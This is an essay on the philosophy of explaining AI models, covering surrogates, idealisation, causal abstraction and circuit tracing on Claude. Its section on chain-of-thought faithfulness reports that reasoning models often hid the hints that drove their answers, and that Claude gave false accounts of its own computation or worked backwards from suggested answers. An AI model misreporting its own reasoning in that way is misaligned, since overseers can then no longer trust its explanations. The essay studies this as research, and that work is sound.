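Designers of explanation methods usually choose the form of the answer first, such as a decision tree or a linear formula. *Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) proposes starting with the question. The user and the designer first work out R, the kind of explanation the user wants. The designer must then either build an explainer that takes the black box and an input and returns an explanation of that kind, or show that no such explainer is possible. Naik and Turán reduce the contrast class to "why f(X) and not something else", where f(X) is the black box's output. For a lender with two possible outputs, this always means "why reject and not approve", which leaves out the colleague and the friend. Naik and Turán say that designers could restore the full contrast class.

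One of Naik and Turán's examples concerns networks that classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, like the atoms and bonds in a molecule. They count a graph as positive if its radius is at most 2, meaning that some central point is within two steps of every other point. A scientist interested in the radius would want to see such a point and the routes from it. An existing method, GNNExplainer, weights each line by its importance to the network's classification, and its final step uses these weights to select lines. Naik and Turán changed that step to suit this scientist. For a graph with 10 points and 15 lines, their version returned a tree of routes from a central point to all the others.

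The tree is a good reason to agree with the classification, because it proves that the radius is at most 2. But it would prove this whatever the network had computed, so it is weak evidence about how the network reached its answer. Naik and Turán accept explanations of either the model or the world. Users need to be told which kind they are getting.

Müller and colleagues recommend Naik and Turán's work as a starting point for designing the interfaces of a SToBB. In their view, interfaces draw explanations from the stored record of observations and the surrogate, but the record is not itself an explanation. When they do, they may rearrange its contents or add background that the user needs, but only the documented update procedure can alter the record itself. Where possible, users should also be able to trace an answer back to the observations behind it.

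This division of labour lets maintainers check the record's fit without guessing what people will ask, but it does not ensure that anyone gets an answer to their own question. CoBoT's contrastive interface, for example, searches only boxes for the same features to find the nearest one with a different class. If LIME gave a positive score only to income when the software rejected the applicant who earns 45 and owes 10, the interface's answer can only involve income, even if the applicant asks about the friend's smaller debt. In van Fraassen's terms, LIME has fixed the relevance relation before the user asks anything.

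### Can anything explain anything?

Leaving the relevance relation entirely to users also causes a problem, which the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon pointed out in 1987. In their example, which Lloyd and Anderson describe, someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day that year, and chooses astral influence as the relevance relation. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets then counts as an answer. Kitcher and Salmon concluded that, without limits on the relevance relation, any true statement could be the sole explanation of any other, given a suitable context. If astral influence were the relevance relation for a loan decision, a lender could cite the applicant's star sign, and the answer would be relevant by definition.

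Lloyd and Anderson, following the philosopher Alan Richardson, reply that van Fraassen does set limits, because van Fraassen wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors qualify, and the asker's interests then select among them. A scientist should therefore refuse the astrological question instead of looking for the best answer to it. Kitcher and Salmon quoted much of this passage but applied it only to judging answers.

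Realists may still object that relevance should depend on how the world is, not on what scientists currently accept. Lloyd and Anderson answer that people can find out which relations are objective only through their best theories. Kitcher and Salmon themselves dismissed astrology by appealing to twentieth-century science.

This seems a sufficient reply about Kennedy, but it offers applicants little protection. Centuries of physics count against astrology, but there is no established science of one lender's software, and the accepted theory of it may be only the surrogate. If the lender has accepted rule A, debt no longer counts as relevant, and the lender would be entitled to refuse the question about the friend, even though debt is the correct answer. A theory that is wrong about the software can therefore exclude good explanations as well as bad ones.

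### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin thinks that surrogates are bound to be wrong about something. The argument, with its unstated steps filled in, runs as follows:

1. If an explanation agreed with the black box on every input, people could use the explanation instead and would not need the black box.
2. People who want a post-hoc explanation do need the black box.
3. So the explanation disagrees with the black box on some inputs.
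4. Wherever it disagrees, it misdescribes the black box.
5. So every post-hoc explanation is wrong about some of the black box's behaviour.
6. People cannot tell in advance which behaviour it is wrong about, so they cannot trust it about any particular decision.

The second step is plausible for large neural networks but not for every black box. The lender's formula is simple, and is a black box only because it is secret. An outsider could work it out exactly, and applicants would still want to know it, because the lender decides which model to use.

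The argument also applies more naturally to surrogates than to counterfactuals, which anyone with access to the black box can check directly. Supporters of counterfactual methods claim that these explanations cannot be false, since they come from the black box itself. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that these methods still distort the black box, because they must pick a few counterfactuals from a great many and present those as the important ones.

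For surrogates of complicated models, the fifth step is hard to deny. Philosophers who defend such surrogates mostly accept it and reject the sixth.

### The comparison with idealised models

Physicists explain the behaviour of gases with the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as though they never interact. Real molecules do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this has almost no effect on how pressure, volume and temperature are related. This false assumption is informative because it shows physicists what they can ignore. At high pressure the law fails, and they use a different one.

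As Sullivan reports, the philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that feature attribution methods idealise black boxes in a similar way. These methods simplify, flag the features that make no difference, and focus on one causal pattern among many. LIME's short formulas, for instance, leave out the features that matter least near a given input. Fleisher grants that an explanation can be simple and plainly wrong, so he treats these three characteristics as evidence of a good idealisation only when the explanation also succeeds in the ordinary ways, such as fitting and predicting the black box's outputs.

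Rule A is simple. It also picks out a real pattern in the software, since raising someone's income while their debt stays the same can turn a rejection into an approval but never the reverse. It does less well at flagging, because leaving out debt implies that debt makes no difference. That is true of people who earn 40 or less, whom the software rejects whatever they owe, and of people who earn more than 140, whom it approves even if they owe 100, the highest debt in the example. For everyone in between, debt can change the decision.

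The gas law also differs from rule A because physicists know that it leaves out interactions between molecules. An applicant who reads rule A has no way of knowing that the software uses debt at all.

Fleisher's comparison shows that a false explanation can be legitimate, but it gives little help in deciding which ones are. Sullivan similarly objects that Fleisher describes what attribution methods aim at without testing whether they achieve it. Some idealisations fail. In 2021, for example, the Dutch health institute RIVM had a nitrogen pollution model that treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, to save computation, but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the restriction was later removed.

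### Sullivan's conditions

Sullivan's framework sets four conditions meant to separate successful idealisations from deceptive explanations. First, the explanation needs a purpose that suits the setting, such as helping someone understand a decision or telling them how to reverse it. Second, whoever produces it must follow an idealising practice that they can justify for that purpose. Third, they must turn the values behind that practice into a definite test, and the explanation must pass it. Fourth, its recipients must understand what it is for and where it stops being reliable.

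For the second condition, Sullivan provisionally adopts the philosopher Michael Strevens's minimalist idealisation, which permits falsehoods only about things that make no difference to the outcome. Sullivan then offers three possible tests. Rule A's results on each test follow, with all 20,301 possible applicants counted equally.

| Test | Requirement | Result for rule A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Map | The explanation gives the same output as the black box on every input | Fails: wrong about 4,150 applicants |
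| Elimination | The black box's decision stays the same without the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant | Passes for 10,201 applicants |
| Probability | The explanation meets one of the other tests more often than some threshold | Meets the map test for 80% of applicants, and for 97% of those who owe 20 or less |

The elimination test needs interpretation because the software cannot run without a figure for debt. In the table, an applicant passes only if the decision would be the same for every debt from 0 to 100. The known applicant who earned 60 and owed 10 fails on this reading, since a debt of 20 would have led to a rejection. If removing debt meant setting it to zero, the same applicant would pass. Sullivan does not settle which reading is right, and the choice makes a large difference.

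On the stricter reading, rule A gives the right decision for 5,950 applicants for whom debt could still have changed the outcome. They would find no error if they compared rule A with their own decision, but it could mislead them about what would happen if their income or debt changed. For example, someone who earns 45 and owes 30 would conclude from rule A that an income of 55 would be enough, but the software would still reject them at that income. This is a good reason to use the elimination test alongside the map test, as Sullivan suggests may be necessary.

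The probability test is the hardest to justify, although it is the easiest to pass. Sullivan thinks even 80% may be too low to show that an explanation identifies what caused the decisions, and points out that users may want the actual reason for a decision, not the most probable one. A developer looking for faults in a model might reasonably accept a lower standard.

So rule A is a fair idealisation for someone who earns 35, but it is deceptive for the applicant who earns 45 and wonders about the friend's smaller debt. A manager who wants a rough idea of who gets loans could use the rule if most applicants owe little. In every case, Sullivan's last condition requires the lender to say that the rule ignores debt.

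Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP probably distort more than minimalism allows. In a 2019 comparison, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often scored lower. In 2020, other researchers used classifiers built to deceive and got both LIME and SHAP to produce explanations that hid the most important feature. This shows that the methods can fail badly, but not how often they fail on ordinary models. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had run the elimination test.

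A counterfactual explanation can be true of a model and still be bad advice. Suppose the lender truthfully tells the applicant who earns 45 and owes 10 that an income of 60 would have been enough. The applicant borrows 15 to retrain and gets a job that pays 60, but now owes 25, and the software rejects them again. The explanation was correct about the software, which treats income and debt as separate inputs, but it left out the debt the applicant would take on to raise their income. An explanation meant as advice has to be right about such connections in the world, and Sullivan notes that most methods for generating advice do not try to model them.

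As one remedy, Sullivan considers using LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together, just as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. Each method could then make up for weaknesses in the others. But this would require a rule for combining the methods when they disagree. Several explanations at once can also confuse people, so this approach would suit auditors better than applicants.

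### Truth within stated limits

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends post-hoc methods for a narrower purpose, scientific research with models that researchers can freely inspect. Its central idea is bounded factivity, the view that an explanation has to be true only within limits that its users openly acknowledge. Oh adds that an explanation only suggests a hypothesis about nature, which scientists then test against what they know of the subject and against new evidence.

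Oh's example is a 2024 study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to detect type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Accounts of the disease usually centre on the insulin-producing beta cells, but the best network focused on two other kinds of cell and on nerve structures. The explanations also led the researchers to measure how far fat cells lie from the islets, the clusters of cells that produce hormones. The fat cells were significantly closer in patients with diabetes, after accounting for age, sex and body mass index.

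This success did not depend on the explanation being accurate. Once the researchers had measured the distances, those measurements supported the finding even if the attribution scores had misdescribed the network. An applicant usually has no such independent check.

We can state limits for rule A. Among the 4,221 possible applicants who owe 20 or less, it is wrong about 110, and among those who owe exactly 10 it is never wrong. But only someone who already knew that debt matters would think of stating the limit in terms of debt. Oh admits that bounded factivity does not yet have measurable criteria, and leaves open what limits would be sufficient.

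Oh also replies to Rudin directly, arguing that a readable model is itself a simplification of the world, so accepting one is like accepting a surrogate that simplifies a black box. This comparison overlooks a difference that matters to loan applicants. A lender's readable rule may be wrong about who will repay, but it describes exactly how the lender decides, while a surrogate can be wrong about both. Oh's reply is more persuasive for scientists, who care about the model mainly as a way of learning about something else.

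### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine that last step, from the model to the world. They describe a chain, f ← h* ← g*, where f is the phenomenon, h* is a model trained to predict it, and g* is an explanation of the model. Each arrow points from an approximation to the thing it approximates. The model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and the explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the model. Scientists often want to conclude that the phenomenon itself works in the way the explanation describes. Oh and Jin argue that this does not follow, however reliable the model is and however faithful the explanation.

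In the lending example, f is whether people repay, h* is the software and g* is an account of the software. Suppose the software predicts repayment perfectly and the lender publishes its exact formula. Readers then know that the software subtracts debt from income, but they don't know whether debt causes missed payments, because insecure work might cause both.

Oh and Jin support their argument with three cases, the first of which is real. In 2021 DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted some areas that had nothing to do with the disease, including the markers that indicate the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the networks used them. The markers happened to predict the diagnosis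 because the positive and negative images had come from different sources. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. A better account of the networks would have described their use of the markers more precisely, but only knowledge about X-rays could show that the markers were irrelevant to the disease.

Testing at new hospitals exposed that error, but it could not do so in the second case, where sick patients lie differently from healthy ones everywhere that anyone can test. A network that detects posture would then make the same predictions as one that detects disease, however many hospitals were added. A sick patient who lay like a healthy one would distinguish them, but no such patient turns up by chance. Researchers would have to create such a case, for example by altering an image to add signs of disease, or find a ward that positions everyone the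 same way. Either approach requires knowledge of the disease or the hospital that neither the network nor its explanation supplies.

In the third case, the model matches the phenomenon on every possible input. Two such models can still produce the same outputs through different internal steps, and perhaps only one set of steps, or neither, resembles the phenomenon's own. Both models are perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist whose model has the right steps will believe something true, but by luck, since a scientist with the other model would believe something false on equally good evidence.

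One could try to avoid this problem by building known causes into the model's design, so that it has to work as the phenomenon does. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model would describe the phenomenon correctly, as far as the built-in structure goes. But explaining the model would not be a way of discovering that structure, since the designers put it there. The third case arises again in the details that the designers left open.

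Post-hoc explanations can still suggest how a phenomenon might work, provided that other evidence makes the suggestion worth pursuing. In the diabetes study, for example, the researchers found by measurement that fat cells lie closer to the islets, but the idea that these cells impair the islets remains a hypothesis. Oh and Jin concede that careful scientists already work this way and would not announce a mechanism because of an attribution score alone. They are therefore mainly warning people who expect better explanation methods to make the other evidence unnecessary.

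### Neither empiricist nor realist

Defenders of idealisation are more lenient than van Fraassen about fit. To accept rule A without qualification, a constructive empiricist has to believe that it matches everything observable that the software does. Someone who uses the rule as an idealisation can keep it while knowing that it is wrong about a fifth of possible applicants. Minimalists are stricter than van Fraassen about causes. They require that whatever an explanation leaves out makes no difference to the decision, whereas a constructive empiricist can accept a theory without believing what it implies about causes.

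Realists want an explanation to be true of how the model computes its outputs, whereas minimalists require only that it be true of part of that computation. Minimalists would accept rule A for someone who earns 35, even though the rule omits a subtraction that the software performs.

Purpose also has a different role in Sullivan's framework, where it helps to determine which falsehoods are acceptable. A rule can therefore be good enough for a manager but not for an applicant. Van Fraassen lets people's interests decide which question they are asking and which theory is convenient, but whether a theory is empirically adequate does not depend on who uses it. Realists say the same about whether a theory is true.

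Oh and Jin's cases divide the two philosophies differently if we apply them to the disease rather than the network. A constructive empiricist has a reason to care about the second case, because a network that detects posture would be wrong about a sick patient who lay like a healthy one. Van Fraassen's standard covers every such patient who ever exists, even those no doctor sees. In the third case, the two models agree about every patient, actual or possible, so a constructive empiricist could accept either one. A realist would still want to know which one works the way the disease does.

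## Realism: explanations as accounts of how the model computes

People can describe a model's computation in very different terms, for example by listing a network's weights or its goals. Some of these descriptions are much easier to establish than others, so the case for realism depends on which kind the realist means.

### From weights to beliefs

The safest claim about how a model computes concerns its weights and the arithmetic that combines them with an input. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that a complete trace of this arithmetic, which they call the straightforward explanation, is always available and amounts to a proof that the given input produces the given output. Nobody doubts that this explanation is true, but it is rarely concise enough to be useful.

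A bolder realist claims that the network follows a particular algorithm, such as subtracting debt from income and comparing the result with 40. This claim summarizes a great deal of arithmetic in two steps, and it could be false even if those steps always gave the same decision as the network.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates claims about algorithms from claims about representations, which are internal patterns that stand for something, such as Paris or debt. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three tests for a representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. If a pattern of activity in a lender's network represents high debt, a probe should be able to read high debt from it. Deleting that information should make the network worse at its task. Inserting it while the network processes an applicant with little debt should make the network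 treat that applicant as a heavy borrower. The probes that read sentiment from random copies of BERT passed at most the first of these tests.

Chalmers is most interested in a stronger claim still, that a system has something like beliefs and desires. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a system with "kill" and "humans" active might represent either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The system's attitude matters too. In one of Chalmers's examples, a system might believe that lenders often refuse loans to members of some demographic group, or it might have their refusal as a goal. Chalmers would like researchers to build "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. To avoid arguing about whether machines have minds, he allows for generalised attitudes that even a thermostat could have, since it plausibly represents the temperature as 60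 degrees and aims at 70.

### A test for "the network implements this algorithm"

Researchers who call an explanation faithful usually mean roughly that it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", as Jacovi and Goldberg put it in 2020. They trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper by Harrington and colleagues. Jacovi and Goldberg admitted that their definition left open what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two of them. They also ruled out asking people to judge faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model.

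Causal abstraction offers a way to make the comparison. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each step of the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the part has the same effect on the output as changing the step. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. Their hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. They test this with an interchange intervention:

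1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activity at L, which should encode 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite L with the recorded activity.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

If C is the algorithm and N the network, the requirement is that

C(a; S ← a′) = N(a; L ← a′)

for every pair of inputs a and a′, where the arrow means "takes the value it has on". The location that holds z has to pass the same kind of test. There are 1,000 possible inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs, and a single pair proves little. In fact, the swap above would also give 12 if L held y + z, because 1 + 5 + 6 is 12 as well. Taking the activity from (4, 5, 9) would separate the two hypotheses, since one predicts 12 and the other 15.

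Swapping intermediate results between runs can distinguish computations that give the same output for every ordinary input. Suppose one lender's program subtracts debt from income and approves if the difference exceeds 40, while another's adds 40 to the debt and approves if income exceeds the total. The programs make the same decision for all 20,301 possible applicants. Suppose each program is then run on someone who earns 60 and owes 10, but its intermediate result is replaced with the one it computed for someone who earns 90 and owes 30. Both programs would normally approve both people. After the swap, the subtracting program has a difference of 60 and still approves, while the adding program compares an income of 60 with a threshold of 70 and rejects.

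Geiger and colleagues tested the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network based on BERT got 88% of a hard test right, and swaps showed that it partly followed the structure of a logical algorithm for the task. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no such structure. Matches are usually partial, so researchers measure how often the network's output after a swap agrees with the algorithm's. This figure is called interchange intervention accuracy, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to quantify approximate abstractions.

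Networks often spread a variable over many units that also do other things, so researchers look for an alignment map, a reversible mathematical transformation that gives each variable its own coordinates. They make the swap in those coordinates and then translate back. But a flexible enough map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. In one experiment, the alignment was 100% accurate on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Saying that a network implements an algorithm is therefore uninformative unless researchers restrict the maps. Most researchers allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of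 Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

### The no-miracles argument for networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions. An explanation must be about the network itself, not the larger system of prompts and tools around it. It must refer to things that are real, as far as anyone knows. It must give the causal steps from input to output without gaps, and it must be falsifiable. Rule A, "approve if income exceeds 50", fails the third condition if the only evidence for it is that it matches a network's decisions.

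Their Explanatory View Hypothesis is that trained networks already contain explanations of their own behaviour, as computations over learned representations, and that researchers can extract them. They call the ideal such explanation the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate results it gives match the network's activations at each layer. This is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's standard because it specifies what has to match.

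To show that there is something to extract, they adapt an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". They use it once for the network and once for the researcher's explanation of the network. The version for the network runs:

1. Trained networks make accurate predictions about new cases.
2. If nothing inside them corresponded even roughly to things and laws in the world, this success would be a miracle.
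3. We should prefer an ordinary reason for success to a miracle.
4. So networks contain representations of real things, and an ur-explanation built from them.

The version for the explanation runs:

1. A researcher's explanation predicts the activations at each layer very well.
2. Those activations pass Harding's tests for representations when researchers intervene on them.
3. It would be a miracle if such an explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation.
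4. So the explanation is probably roughly faithful.

From the two versions together they also conclude that each network has only one ur-explanation, although none of these premises rules out a second.

### Van Fraassen's replies

Van Fraassen accepts that science is successful, and would presumably say the same of networks, but he denies that truth is needed to explain the success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his comparison with evolution, in which theories are born into "a jungle red in tooth and claw" and only the successful ones survive. The comparison applies almost literally to networks, because training adjusts their weights to reduce errors and developers discard those that still predict badly. It is therefore no surprise that the networks in use predict well.

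Selection alone does not explain why a survivor does well on new cases. Van Fraassen answers that it has captured regularities in what people can observe, which need not involve the causes that interest a scientist. The networks that detected COVID-19 from the side markers on chest X-rays relied on such a regularity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the markers were real things too, but then we can learn very little from a network's success about which real things it represents.

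Realists about the model don't need this part of the argument. Physicists have to argue that electrons exist, but engineers can show that a network goes through internal steps by printing them. It is still uncertain whether anyone can summarise those steps in terms that people understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the belief that someone can the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They describe it as a conjecture on which the whole field depends, and offer no arguments for it.

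The preference for an ordinary reason over a miracle can also be questioned. *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, which defends Putnam's argument, treats it as a case of inference to the best explanation, the rule that we should believe the best explanation we have. Van Fraassen rejects this rule. He points out that a theory's empirical adequacy would also explain its success, so realists have to show that its truth explains that success better. This is hard to show when the theory is about electrons and its rivals agree with it about everything observable. A false account of a network's steps, however, will often make a false prediction about what happens when someone alters one of them.

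Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a good example of such a prediction in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and found internal features that seemed to represent Texas and that promoted "Austin". If this account is right, replacing the Texas features with California features should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did. If the model relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, there would be no reason to expect this change, although the researchers think such a link operates alongside the two-step route through Texas.

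Lindsey and colleagues explain that their way of intervening guarantees some of the effects on internal features that their account predicts. Agreement on those effects is less informative, so they put most weight on changes in the model's output. Their published cases are also a selected sample, drawn from the prompts for which their method gave satisfying insight, about a quarter of those they tried. However, they fixed the labels for their features before measuring the effects of the interventions, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

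### False explanations that pass

Van Fraassen's reply about successful false theories, such as Newton's account of the tides, has a counterpart in interpretability. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. A benchmark had suggested that models might use the schoolbook method, in which an internal variable records whether to carry a one. If so, the model's answer to 27 + 64, which requires a carry, should change from 91 to 81 when that variable is replaced with its value from 18 + 11, which does not. The standard alignment maps could not produce this change reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map could.

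The researchers then deleted the two directions in the model's activity that the map had used. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. The model could evidently add almost as well without its supposed carrying variable. They concluded that the map had joined one direction, along which activity differs between sums that carry and sums that don't, to another, along which activity can push the answer up or down by ten. They could also use the same carrying signal to change answers by amounts other than ten. Changing the model's answers through the map therefore doesn't show how the model itself adds.

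Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, so swaps alone cannot show that an explanation is faithful. This is a weaker objection to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, because the carrying variable also fails Harding's test that deleting a representation should make the model worse. The deletion result is strong evidence but not proof, since networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Still, the researchers exposed the false explanation by altering the model again, whereas nobody could alter the solar system to test Newton's theory.

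Van Fraassen's remaining reply is that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. If nobody has thought of the true explanation, choosing carefully among the others will not produce it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the Claude research, gives an example. It mentions two natural guesses about how the model adds, a memorised table of sums and the schoolbook method. Neither turned out to be right, so someone who had picked the better of the two would have been wrong.

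Philosophers disagree about how widely this objection applies. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, argues that it refutes only poorly formulated versions of inference to the best explanation. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* argues that it should worry many antirealists as much as realists. Stathis Psillos similarly charged that van Fraassen's arguments, if they worked, would undermine his own empiricism. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, replied in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997). Van Fraassen at least avoids the simplest form of the charge, because he doesn't tell people to believe even that the best explanation is empirically adequate. Someone who maintains a surrogate is more exposed to it, since every set of boxes the program considers may predict poorly for the next applicant.

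The objection is somewhat weaker when the target is a network. Researchers can alter a network's parts, which helps to show that a hypothesis is missing, even though it doesn't supply the hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues work with a replacement model, a more readable copy of Claude's computation, and for each prompt they calculate the gap between the copy's activations and the real ones. They include that gap in their diagrams as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. A large gap is a sign that their explanations leave much out, whereas physicists have no similar record of what their theories of electrons omit.

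### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The addition study shows why realists look beyond a model's outputs. Lindsey and colleagues used a method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). It replaces parts of the model with features, which are units that often respond to something recognisable, and draws a graph of which features promote which others. The version for Claude had 30 million features.

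For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 promote a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 promote a feature for sums ending in 5. The model outputs 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers also asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the first answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do arithmetic by a separate process.

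A list of correct sums could not expose the mistake in the model's account, because estimating and carrying give the same answer whenever the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. A wrong answer may not expose it either. If the model's estimate for 36 + 59 were 88, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also what a person gets by forgetting to carry. A pattern of errors would be more useful, because a poor estimate could also turn 83 into 73 for 31 + 52, where the schoolbook method has no carry to forget.

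Interventions can do better, but only if the competing accounts predict different outputs. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal citation, where the volume number was 36 and the sum was 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998. This confirms that the feature sets the last digit, but the schoolbook method also predicts 1998, because 9 + 9 carries a one just as 6 + 9 does. A test that separates the two accounts could replace the feature during 36 + 59 with the feature for a pair that does not carry, such as 1 and 2. If the model carries, it should lose the extra ten and output 83, whereas if it combines a last digit with a separate estimate near 92, it should output 93.

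The graph could mislead because it describes the replacement model, and some of the indirect effects it predicts may not exist in Claude. A later paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability reports, adds that such graphs omit the computations in the model's attention layers, which move information from one word to another. So the parallel estimates are well supported but probably incomplete, and the evidence against carrying is stronger than the evidence that the graph is complete.

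### Does written reasoning report what drove the answer?

Claude gave its account of the sum after answering. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, and this is often the only explanation a user sees. If a lender used such a model, an applicant might receive several paragraphs about income and debt. Researchers have tested in several ways whether such text describes what led to the answer.

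One way to test whether a chain of thought is faithful is to ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that suggests an answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, models trained to reason by reinforcement learning acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. At that rate, if a note saying "the branch manager expects a rejection" changed the decision for 100 loan applicants, fewer than 20 of them would receive an explanation that mentioned the note.

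*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more encouraging test, which found three reasoning models (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training. That test used a single set of questions and only hints that appealed to the user's opinion. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

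The paragraphs about income and debt might describe real influences even though they leave out the hint. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a way to test the reasons that a chain of thought does give. Researchers take the factors it presented as decisive, alter them in the prompt, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. If the text attributes the decision to an applicant's debt, for example, the researcher would reduce the debt and ask again.

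Researchers also edit the reasoning. According to *Lie to Me*, an earlier study of Claude models cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* similarly inserts an error and checks whether the rest of the text follows it. If the answer never changes, the written steps probably did not affect it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well.

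Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that we may think of chains of thought as "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have no effect on the answer. That seems too strong for tasks where the model needs them. Suppose a model adding 36 and 59 writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before it answers, and changing the 15 to 14 changes the final answer to 94. The written steps are then part of how the model got its answer, and "it carried the one" describes them fairly, although they do not describe how the model got from 6 and 9 to 15. Claude gave much the same account of how it added 36 and 59, but that account was wrong because Claude had already produced 95 by other means.

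Looking inside a model can help when its written explanation is plausible. Anthropic reports that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, researchers found features for an intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation of which they found no trace. Their method captures only a fraction of the computation, so it could have missed the calculation. The finding that Claude sometimes worked backwards from a suggested answer to find steps that would lead to it is more convincing.

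Most of these tests need only prompts and text, so an empiricist who cares only about outputs can run them. Without taking any view about the model's internals, the empiricist can discover that a chain of thought left out a hint. The addition case differs because the false account and the true one predict the same answer to every sum.

### When interventions count as observations

If readings of a network's activations can count as observations, the results of altering those activations seem to count too. "Overwriting these units changed 91 to 81" describes what an engineer saw on a screen. Geiger and colleagues remark that networks are closed systems in which researchers can observe and manipulate anything, so they don't face the usual problem of unobservable causes.

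Causal abstraction removes much of the disagreement between realists and empiricists. Under this approach, "the network implements this algorithm" means that the network and the algorithm behave the same way under all the relevant swaps, which an empiricist can accept without believing in anything hidden. If replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2 gives 93, the carrying account fails by both the empiricist's and the realist's standards.

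Van Fraassen's account of experiments suggests how an empiricist could do mechanistic research. Realists take Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge as a discovery about electrons, but van Fraassen describes it as "filling in a value for a quantity" that the theory had left open. Finding a feature for sums near 92 could similarly fill a gap in a theory of Claude's behaviour. The researcher could talk about the model's estimates, use them to predict the result of the next intervention, and remain agnostic about whether the feature really represents a sum.

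Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition excludes this because it requires explanations to refer to real things. They note that antirealists may be able to produce only explanations of another kind. But the agnostic would run the same experiments and reject the same false accounts, so the exclusion seems mainly a matter of naming. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes, including how much precision the interpreter needs. Both sides still have to decide when a finding inside a network supports a claim about its mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose five principles for deciding this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

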